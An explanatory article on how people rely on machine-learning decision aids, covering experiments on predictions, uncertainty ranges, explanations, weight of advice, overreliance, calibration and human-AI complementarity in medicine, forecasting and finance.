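# How people use machine-learning decision aids: the effects of predictions, uncertainty estimates and explanations on human judgement

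## What a decision aid shows and how reliance is measured

A decision aid gives a person a model's output about a case and leaves the decision to them. The output may be a diagnosis, a forecast or a risk score, and the model has usually learned to produce it from records of past cases. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools to inform judges' pretrial release decisions. Hospitals use models that warn of sepsis, and employment services have tried tools that recommend a programme for each jobseeker.

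People vary a good deal in how they use the output. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool for recommending employment programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. One widely deployed sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those who had sepsis, which gives doctors some reason to stop reading its alerts. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the decisions people will make with it, so researchers have to give people the aid and record what they do.

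### One verdict, several displays

Suppose a doctor is looking at a photograph of a dark spot on a patient's skin. The spot is either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A model classifies the same photograph as "melanoma". If the screen shows only that label, the doctor has a point prediction, which is a single label or number with no statement of how uncertain it is.

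The screen could instead read "melanoma, 80%". The 80% is a confidence score, the model's stated probability that its answer in this case is right. The score is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model with a numerical output can give a range. For example, a model that estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample could report "between 40% and 60%" rather than "50%". Confidence scores and ranges are both uncertainty estimates. The screen could also give the doctor an explanation, which is information about why the model gave its output. It might shade the parts of the photograph that most influenced the output, show similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or add a short paragraph about the spot's uneven border.

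Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to judge 12 skin photographs each, and randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: the verdict with a confidence score, a heat map over the photograph, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The model was right on 10 of the 12 photographs for every participant, so the groups saw different displays but equally accurate advice.

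Whether an aid helps can depend on what it displays. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) trained one image model to sort skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They tested it with 302 raters, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, who had to choose one of the seven diagnoses for each lesion. The raters' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when they saw similar images of known diagnosis, or when they saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, which does not single out one diagnosis.

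### Why a model may be unsure

The uncertainty in a score of 60% can have quite different causes, one of which is chance. If two people have moles that look the same in photographs and only one of the moles later turns cancerous, a doctor could not have told which from the photographs, and the best forecast available was a probability.

Uncertainty can also come from a lack of knowledge, which more or better data would reduce. The model in the Tschandl experiment was trained on curated images of pigmented lesions. When the researchers tested it on photographs patients had taken, which included unpigmented lesions and low-quality shots, the share of correct specific diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. Training on more photographs like these would probably have helped.

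Ambiguity exists when the evidence permits several readings or when the relevant probabilities are unknown. Xu and colleagues describe a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with abnormal features, that the model classified as melanoma. Doctors look for signs of melanoma such as asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a large diameter. A mole like this one can partly show some of those signs, and two careful doctors could disagree about whether its border is irregular. The relevant probabilities would be unknown if, for example, nobody knew how common melanoma was among the patients who send in photographs. This second kind of ambiguity overlaps with lack of knowledge, and researchers differ on how to separate the two.

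A doctor who sees only "60%" has to guess whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from chance, and the sensible next step may depend on which it is. A sharper photograph can help with missing knowledge but not with chance.

### Answering first, or seeing the advice first

Many experiments on decision aids borrow their set-up from research on how people take advice from one another. In the judge–advisor design, the participant, called the judge, gives a first answer alone, then sees advice and gives a final answer. The advisor was originally another person and is now often a model. Researchers can compare the two answers to see what changed after the advice appeared. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on models appropriately. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice. Four showed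 the advice from the start, and some of these ran both designs.

The judge–advisor design has two drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions, people do not make a separate judgement before they see the model's output. People may also stick to their first answer simply because they have already given it. Showing the advice from the start avoids both problems, but the researcher then has to estimate what participants would have answered alone, using data from people who worked without the aid.

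Some experiments adapt the basic designs. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each photograph before they saw the model's verdict. The others saw the photograph and verdict together, then reconsidered with the verdict hidden, so that everyone did two rounds. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) put two weeks between the two answers. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then with a model's estimate on screen. The gap makes it harder for an expert to remember and defend the first answer. It also adds noise, since an expert who looks twice at a difficult image may well give two different numbers even without advice.

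### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's, divided by the distance between those two estimates.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the model estimates 50%, and the pathologist settles on 36%. She has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 would mean she adopted it. If she had gone down to 24% instead, the value would be −0.3 because she would have moved away from the model's estimate. Values above 1 mean a person went past the model's estimate.

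If both estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them (a weight of 0.5) is sensible because some of the errors cancel. Rosbach and colleagues summarise research in which the average weight given to outside advice in general was nearer 0.3, so people tend to favour their own first estimate. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with a model's help gave its advice a weight of about 0.54. Neither figure shows whether people were right to move as far as they did. If the true share in the example is 30%, the pathologist's first estimate was correct, and her weight of 0.3 reflects a move away from the right answer.

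The formula also gives no weight when the first estimate equals the model's, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly agree, a small change can produce a large weight, so moving from 49 to 52 when the model's estimate is 50 gives a weight of 3. Researchers often drop cases with small gaps and set any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did both in an experiment on forecasts, and found weights of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. A statistical model of how people combined their first forecast with the advice gave a weight of 0.55 for both. If one paper reports 0.41 and another reports 0.55, the difference may therefore come from the method of calculation.

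Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1 because it ignores direction. It divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still separating her from the model's estimate. This means that a move away from the model can score the same as a move toward it. A pathologist who goes from 30% to 20% when the model's estimate is 50% has a weight of advice of −0.5, but the variant gives her 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. The researchers also fitted a regression to the experts' final estimates. The model's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and its weight increased under time pressure.

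### Overreliance and underreliance

When the answer is yes or no, a person cannot move partway toward the model's answer, so researchers count cases instead. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right and the person is wrong. The person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how different scoring schemes treat these combinations, and the table shows the two common schemes.

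| First answer | Model | Final answer | Score from the final answer alone | Score from the change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No score |
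| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | No score |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | No score |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | No score |

The schemes differ in how they treat cases where the person's first answer already matched the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that researchers cannot infer reliance in those cases. A doctor who diagnoses melanoma before seeing the model give the same answer, and then keeps that diagnosis, may have paid no attention to the model. If the spot is a mole, the scheme based only on final answers still counts this as overreliance. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used that scheme and ten used the stricter one, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers.

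Plain agreement rates are worse measures of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that accept-or-reject measures do not distinguish people who rely on a model from people who would have given the same answer anyway. For example, a doctor who never looks at a model's output might still agree with it on 80% of photographs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the model's recommendation, given that it differs from their own.

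Psychologists had names for these errors before machine learning was common. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term, and early research on it was in aviation. It covers errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same person can make both errors on the same day, so neither term describes a fixed temperament.

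Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias narrowly, counting only right answers that became wrong after wrong advice, as in the first row of the table. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. The rate was about 7% of all aided estimates, and the earlier medical research they cite found 6% to 11%. Because all aided estimates include those where the model was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, the rate must have been higher among the cases where wrong advice could have spoiled a right answer. However, the experts' two answers were two weeks apart, so some experts may have crossed the 25% line without any influence from the model.

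To mislead raters, Tschandl and colleagues altered the displayed probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. This turned a median accuracy gain of 9.5 points into a median loss of 6.3 points. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, were susceptible.

### Trust, reliance and performance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far the final decision follows the model's output. Performance is whether the decision is right. A more demanding standard is complementarity, which means that the person and model together do better than either alone. For some decisions, researchers can measure only trust and reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives the example of personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer.

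How much people trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A doctor with forty patients waiting may follow a model she distrusts, and a doctor who trusts a model may overrule it on a case she feels sure about. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on the system correlated with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). The answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so the questionnaire was a poor substitute for observing what people did.

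More reliance can also mean worse decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues describe ten yes-or-no decisions in which the model is right on seven. A doctor who follows those seven recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones is right every time. If a new interface leads her to follow all ten, her reliance rises from 70% to 100% and her accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. Accuracy can also vary while reliance stays the same. A doctor who follows seven recommendations can have 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% accuracy, depending on which seven she follows. She gets 40% if she accepts all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones.

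The same arithmetic can make an aid look more helpful than it is. Suppose the doctor cannot tell good advice from bad and follows a random half of it. Her expected accuracy is 50%. If she instead follows 90% of it, still at random, her expected accuracy rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. She is no better at spotting the model's mistakes, but an experiment that recorded only accuracy would show a clear improvement.

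In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the average result for the public combined two opposite effects. Showing people the model's verdict and a confidence score raised their accuracy by 8.6 points on the photographs the model got right and lowered it by 14.6 points on those it got wrong. Because the model was right on ten photographs and wrong on two, the average gain was just under 5 points. If the model had been wrong on half the photographs and people had reacted in the same way, the same display would have lowered their accuracy by 3 points.

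## A single prediction, a range or a full distribution

Some decision aids show only a point prediction, such as 240 units sold next month or 45 points scored in tonight's game. Two influential sets of experiments on how people treat a single number reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, given their application data. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw how each one turned out. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence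 in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, used the judge–advisor design with tasks such as estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm relied on it more.

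Differences in design could explain the results. Participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. They could also move partway towards its estimate, whereas the 2015 participants had to use all of the model's forecasts or none of them. The 2019 experiments mainly compared an algorithm with other people, while the 2015 participants were mostly comparing a model with themselves. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

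Seeing an adviser's track record can make people either less or more likely to follow the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied …* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports three experiments in which baseball fans predicted how many hits two teams would make. Half of the fans first saw the adviser's recent predictions beside the actual results. In one experiment, this made them 5 percentage points less likely to choose a statistical model's prediction over their own. In another, it lowered their use of a human adviser by 4 points, but that adviser's predictions were random, so it was reasonable to rely on them less. In the remaining experiment, the track record made fans 9 points more likely to follow the model. Those fans had received no other information about how many hits a game usually produces, and they may have realized from the past results how little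 they knew.

### Preferring a human adviser

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three experiments to test whether people who prefer a human adviser use an AI's advice less (reported in Antipov, 2026, *Ненавидите нейросети?*, roughly "Do you hate AI?"). Most of the more than 1,250 participants said they would prefer a human adviser for financial decisions. Participants then made investments with real money at stake, saw a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. The AI's recommendations changed their investments about as much as the humans' did. In one experiment, people with less trust in AI had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI influenced them no less.

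An earlier poster, Musso (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), then played 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between AI and human advisers. However, people with a strong preference gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured. The average preference was 57, close to indifferent, so the result is weaker evidence about people who strongly dislike AI than about people with a mild preference.

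Preference may predict so little because people choosing an adviser compare a person with a machine, and may dislike the machine for reasons that have little to do with its forecasts. Once they have a recommendation on the screen, they compare it with their own first idea instead. Musso and Kappes similarly suggest that people's feelings about the source of advice matter less if the advice looks useful.

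Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to AI. In a field experiment with a large European savings bank, customers followed advice from a human adviser working with an AI more than advice from the AI alone (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*). This suggests that a person's involvement can make an AI's advice more persuasive. It doesn't directly contradict the investment games, which compared an AI with a human rather than with a human–AI pair.

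People's willingness to use AI also depends on the task. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, announced by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, but readily turn to AI for tasks such as forecasting stock trends. In its framework, the difference depends on how capable people think the AI is and how much they think the decision calls for personal treatment.

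### How much weight a model deserves

None of these results shows whether people gave the advice the right weight. Musso and Kappes, for example, did not test whether the recommendations were profitable. A formula gives the right weight when both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent:

weight on the model = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + model's error variance)

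Error variance is the average squared error. Its square root is the standard deviation, which gives a rough idea of the size of a typical miss. To see where the rule comes from, call the weight on the model w. The combined estimate then has an error variance of

(1 − w)² × person's error variance + w² × model's error variance

and the weight in the rule is the value of w that makes this as small as possible.

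Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 units next month, and her guesses have a standard deviation of 40. A model predicts 240. The table shows what she should do at three levels of model accuracy.

| Model's standard deviation | Best weight on the model | Final answer | Standard deviation of the final answer | Standard deviation of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 232 | 18 | 22 |
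| 40 | 0.50 | 220 | 28 | 28 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 212 | 33 | 36 |

Even the worst of the three models deserves some weight. Its errors are larger than the manager's, but averaging the two estimates, with a small weight on the model's, cuts the standard deviation from 40 to 33. If she adopted its estimate outright, the standard deviation would rise to 60. With the best model, she would do better to adopt its estimate of 240, which would give a standard deviation of 20, than to average it equally with her own.

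A manager who sees only the point prediction "240" can't tell which row of the table applies, because the prediction doesn't include the number she needs to use the rule. She has to guess that number from the model's reputation or from how close its prediction is to her own estimate.

She also needs to know her own accuracy, which people generally overestimate, according to research cited by Gaertig and Simmons. If she believed that her standard deviation was 20 when it was really 40, she would give the best model a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Displaying the model's uncertainty would not correct this mistake. The rule needs another term if her errors and the model's are correlated, as they could be if both relied on last year's sales.

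A range can supply the missing number. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the best guess and a 75% interval extends 1.15. A model that predicts 240 with a standard deviation of 20 could report a 95% chance of sales between 201 and 279, or a 75% chance of between 217 and 263. Both statements carry the same information, so a manager who understood them would give the model the same weight in either case.

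### Adding a range to the best guess

Advisers often fear that people will ignore them if they admit uncertainty. Some research supports this fear, finding that people tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge and to choose advisers who give precise estimates. Other studies found that people trust forecasters who give a range at least as much as those who give a single number. Most of this research measured opinions of the adviser, so Gaertig and Simmons measured how people used the advice, in 12 experiments with 17,615 online participants in the United States.

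Participants in the first ten experiments predicted basketball, baseball or American football results a few hours or days before the games. Those in the eleventh predicted on 10 July 2020 how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Those in the twelfth predicted how many of 100 survey respondents had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. Everyone made their own prediction first and then saw an adviser's. The adviser was a human in the sixth and twelfth experiments and a statistical model in the others. Half of the participants (a third in the twelfth experiment) saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. The others saw the same guess with a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Accurate final predictions earned a bonus.

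In nine experiments, participants chose for each item whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's. In the third experiment, they made a single choice for all the games. In the tenth and eleventh, they could revise their own prediction, and the researchers calculated the weight of advice.

| Experiment | What people predicted | Range shown | Following without range | Following with range | Statistically significant? |
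|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball points | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball points | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Baseball hits | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball hits | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball hits | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| 8 | Football points | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
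| 9 | Football points | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10 | Football points | 75% | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| 11 | COVID-19 deaths | 95% | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 12 | Survey answers | 75% or 95% | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% | Yes |

Showing a range made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 experiments, and the increase was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, at about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments and 6 in the survey experiment. Advisers who are nervous about giving a range expect it to make people less likely to follow their advice.

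The last experiment also compared a 75% interval with a 95% interval around the same forecast, and people followed the two almost equally often. This was the correct response because both intervals expressed about the same uncertainty, so the result does not show that people ignore the width of a range. For the question about politics and sports, the best guess was 56 and the two ranges were 50 to 62 and 46 to 66. Dividing the half-widths, 6 and 10, by 1.15 and 1.96 respectively gives a standard deviation of about 5 in both cases.

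The result is also consistent with people ignoring the width of the range. Gaertig and Simmons suspect that people mainly value a sign that an adviser has thought about uncertainty, and care less about how much uncertainty there is. Testing this would require forecasts with the same stated probability but different levels of precision. The sports experiments could not test it because every game in a given experiment had a range of the same width. Football fans, for example, saw a range of 15 points either side of the best guess for every game, so they couldn't use it to tell which predictions deserved more weight.

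A wide range is not always a reason to distrust a model, because the outcome itself may be hard to predict. Chance affects football scores, for example, and this limits the accuracy of a fan's guess as much as the model's.

### Whether more following meant better predictions

Gaertig and Simmons's main analysis measures how much people followed the advice, not whether their final predictions were more accurate with a range than without one. Other results from the same experiments give a good idea of when following the advice more closely would have improved accuracy.

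When the advice was good, the adviser's predictions were closer to the truth on average than the participants' own, so following them more often should have improved accuracy. Most people passed up that improvement, whether or not they saw a range. In the third experiment, the model was better on average, but 82.5% of those who saw ranges still submitted their own predictions for every game.

Adding a range also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In the sixth experiment, the adviser gave random predictions that were worse than the participants' own. Participants followed them 31.1% of the time without a range and 35.4% of the time with one. The seventh experiment compared good advice with random advice. People followed the good advice about 8 percentage points more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but adding a range had much the same effect on both.

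The adviser's ranges in the survey experiment were too narrow. The researchers set its best guess 0, 5 or 11 points from the true answer, with 11-point errors in two fifths of cases, but even its 95% intervals extended at most 10 points either side. These intervals therefore missed the true answer about 40% of the time, whereas calibrated ones would have missed it 5% of the time. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have noticed. They rated the adviser as more accurate when it gave a range, and in an exploratory analysis this accounted for much of the increase in following its advice.

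People seem to use a range to check their own guesses. In eight of the 11 experiments where the researchers could examine this, seeing a range made people significantly more likely to follow the advice if their first prediction fell outside it. In the second experiment, the rate of following the advice in that group rose from 20.8% to 41.9%. The range had much less effect on people whose first prediction fell inside it, and in the COVID-19 experiment they gave the advice less weight than similar people who saw no range (0.37 against 0.43).

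The rule for combining estimates ignores the distance between them because it assumes that both standard deviations are known. But someone unsure how good their own guess is can reasonably learn something from finding it well outside the model's range. A poor range can mislead them, however. In the experiment with random advice, showing the range raised the rate of following the advice from 45.8% to 58.8% among people whose predictions fell outside it, although they would usually have done better to keep their own predictions.

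### Full distributions and many possible futures

A range does not show which values inside it are most likely. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman selling her car. A model's average prediction is $20,000, but it gives a very high probability that the price will be either $17,000 or $23,000.

The shape of that distribution can change whether she should raise or lower her guess. Suppose her guess is $22,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the model gives the two prices, $17,000 and $23,000, equal probability. If she knew only the model's average of $20,000 and its standard deviation of $3,000, the weighting rule would lower her guess to about $21,400. With the full distribution, she can see that her guess is much closer to the upper price. If her errors follow a bell curve, $23,000 is about 20 times as likely as $17,000,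 so she should raise her guess.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether people respond to such differences. Their 95 participants, mostly students and researchers, estimated monthly rents for seven hypothetical flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from the floor area and number of bedrooms. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. One group saw only the number. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of curve: a narrow bell (standard deviation 80), a wide bell (250), a lopsided curve or a curve with two peaks. Every group saw the same prediction, which was the average of each curve.

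Final estimates were furthest from the model's prediction in the group that saw only the number, and closest in the group that saw the narrow bell curve. Even people who saw a curve with two peaks ended up at least as close to the marked prediction as people who saw no curve, although the two-peaked curve gave that prediction very little probability. They seem not to have used the curve's shape, but the evidence is weak because the groups had only about 19 people each and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The groups also did not differ significantly in how much people changed their estimates.

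The experiment also could not show whether the curves made people more accurate, because the researchers used the model's own prediction as the "true" rent. The three participants whose estimates were closest to that prediction received a $30 bonus, so anyone who worked out how estimates were scored had a reason to copy the model, whatever the curve looked like.

An ensemble display also shows a distribution, by plotting samples from it as separate lines, each a possible future. Leffrang and Müller (2021), in *Should I Follow this Model?*, asked 79 students to forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. For each country, the students made a forecast from a chart of past numbers, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. The model's forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% interval, or an ensemble of 20 lines.

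The shaded interval made no detectable difference compared with the single line. That doesn't conflict with the 12 experiments on ranges, since a study of this size could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The ensemble display, however, made the students follow the model less. Their final forecasts were about 45% further from the model's than with the single line.

Leffrang and Müller had expected the opposite. They suggest that students who saw the shaded interval focused on the central line, and that the spread of separate lines made the uncertainty hard to overlook. They also say the 20 lines may have confused people. Shaded intervals can be misread too, and they cite evidence that some people take the ends of a temperature range to be the day's high and low.

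It is unclear whether the students should have followed the model more. Its median error was about 40% smaller than that of their first forecasts, which suggests that they should have. But the model also made some very large errors, and its average error was slightly higher than theirs. The ensemble display helped the students if it led them to resist the forecasts with very large errors in particular, but the researchers did not compare the accuracy of final forecasts across the three displays.

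The clearest evidence that uncertainty estimates improve decisions comes from tasks where people must act on a forecast, such as deciding whether to salt a road. If salting costs £1,000 and an untreated icy road costs £5,000, salting is cheaper on average when the chance of ice is above 20%. A forecast of 2°C does not give that chance, however accurate the forecaster. McGrath and colleagues summarise an experiment in which error bars helped people make more money in a road-salting game, though adding explicit probabilities brought no further improvement. People also earned more in a farming game based on weather forecasts when they saw uncertainty estimates, and they did best with a display simpler than the full distribution.

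## Confidence scores and whether they match accuracy

The rule for salting roads works only if the forecast probabilities are calibrated. If ice forms on half the nights with a 10% forecast, a council that follows the rule will leave many icy roads untreated. The doctor who reads "melanoma, 80%" also depends on calibration.

### How a model produces a score

A classifier is a model that chooses among categories, such as melanoma and mole. It usually computes a number for each category and converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%. Many neural networks do this with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a network computes 2.0 for melanoma and 0.6 for mole. Raising e to those powers gives about 7.4 and 1.8, so the probability of melanoma is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1.8), or about 80%.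 The highest probability serves as the confidence score.

Developers can also get a confidence score by training several models and measuring how far their answers agree. With a language model, they can use the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe confidence estimation for language models as an open area of research.

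These calculations don't guarantee calibration. Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but the network can still give a score of 99% to answers that are wrong one time in five. The only way to find out whether the scores match accuracy is to compare them with known outcomes.

### Measuring calibration

To check a model's calibration, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence score. In each bin, they compare the average score with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with more weight on bins that hold more cases:

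expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs. It gives 60 of its answers a score of 90%, and 54 of those (90%) are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 65%, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The scores match the accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error is zero. An overconfident model might give 60 answers a score of 95%, with 48 (80%) right, and the other 40 a score of 75%, with 26 (65%) right. The gaps between score and accuracy are then 15 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

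The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. For example, a model might score 50 answers at 90% confidence and get 80% of them right, then score another 50 at 60% and get 70% right. The measured error is 10 points if each group has its own bin, but zero if they share one, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 75%.

Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. Platt scaling, for example, fits a curve that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities that match its past accuracy. The correction may not work for new kinds of cases. The skin-lesion model in the Tschandl experiment was much less accurate on patients' own photographs than on curated images, so scores calibrated on the curated images would probably have been too high for the patients' own.

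### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a doctor decide which of its answers to check. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 80% and is right on 80 photographs out of 100. Its expected calibration error is zero, but the 20 wrong answers have the same score as the 80 right ones.

The model that always gives 80% lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists developed the idea to study people's confidence in their own judgements. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, this model has an AUC of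 0.5, the same as random scores. The model that gives scores of 90% and 65% has an AUC of 0.69, and a model whose right answers always outscored its wrong ones would have an AUC of 1.

A model can also have sensitivity without calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a case in which every wrong answer has a confidence of 99%, yet confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. A user who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled, but one who had learned what it meant could spot every mistake. Recalibration would fix this model's scores, but it wouldn't help the model that always gives 80%, because answers with the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterwards. Li and Steyvers note that improving sensitivity usually means changing the model's design or training.

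Models differ in sensitivity, which is how well their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on some datasets. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of open-source language models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have better sensitivity, but the correlation was imperfect (r = 0.84). A buyer who compared these models on accuracy alone could therefore choose one whose confidence scores were of little use.

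### What a good score makes possible

A doctor who is right on 75% of photographs in both groups would do worse than the model in the earlier example when its score is 90% and better when its score is 65%. If she followed the model only when its score was 90%, she would get 84 photographs right, more than she or the model would alone.

| Who decides | Right out of 60 (score 90%) | Right out of 40 (score 65%) | Total right |
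|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Model alone | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Doctor, following the model only at 90% | 54 | 30 | 84 |

The example assumes that the photographs that are hard for the model are no harder than the others for the doctor. If she is instead right on 51 of the 60 photographs with high scores and 24 of the 40 with low scores, her overall accuracy is still 75%. But the same rule now gives her 54 + 24 = 78 correct answers, fewer than the 80 she would get by following the model every time.

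Li and Steyvers turn this reasoning into a general rule. The person should follow the model once its score passes a switch point, where the model's accuracy at that score equals the person's own. The accuracy of the pair is then:

combined accuracy = (share of cases below the switch point × person's accuracy) + share of cases above it that the model gets right

In the doctor's case, this is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.54 = 0.84. To apply the formula more widely, Li and Steyvers assume that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers, once converted to log-odds, follow two bell curves of equal width. The result then depends only on the person's accuracy, the model's accuracy and the distance between the curves, which determines the AUC. For a person who is right 75% of the time on every kind of case, the formula gives these results:

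| Model's accuracy | Model's AUC | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 83% |
| 75% | 0.9 | 87% |

The least accurate model produces the best decisions because the person can tell from its scores when to ignore it. This advantage disappears if the person is rarely right, since they should then follow the model whatever its score. The figures are upper limits because they assume that people know their own accuracy and what each score means, and always act on that knowledge.

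Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer. Each person did 100 rounds with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
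|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

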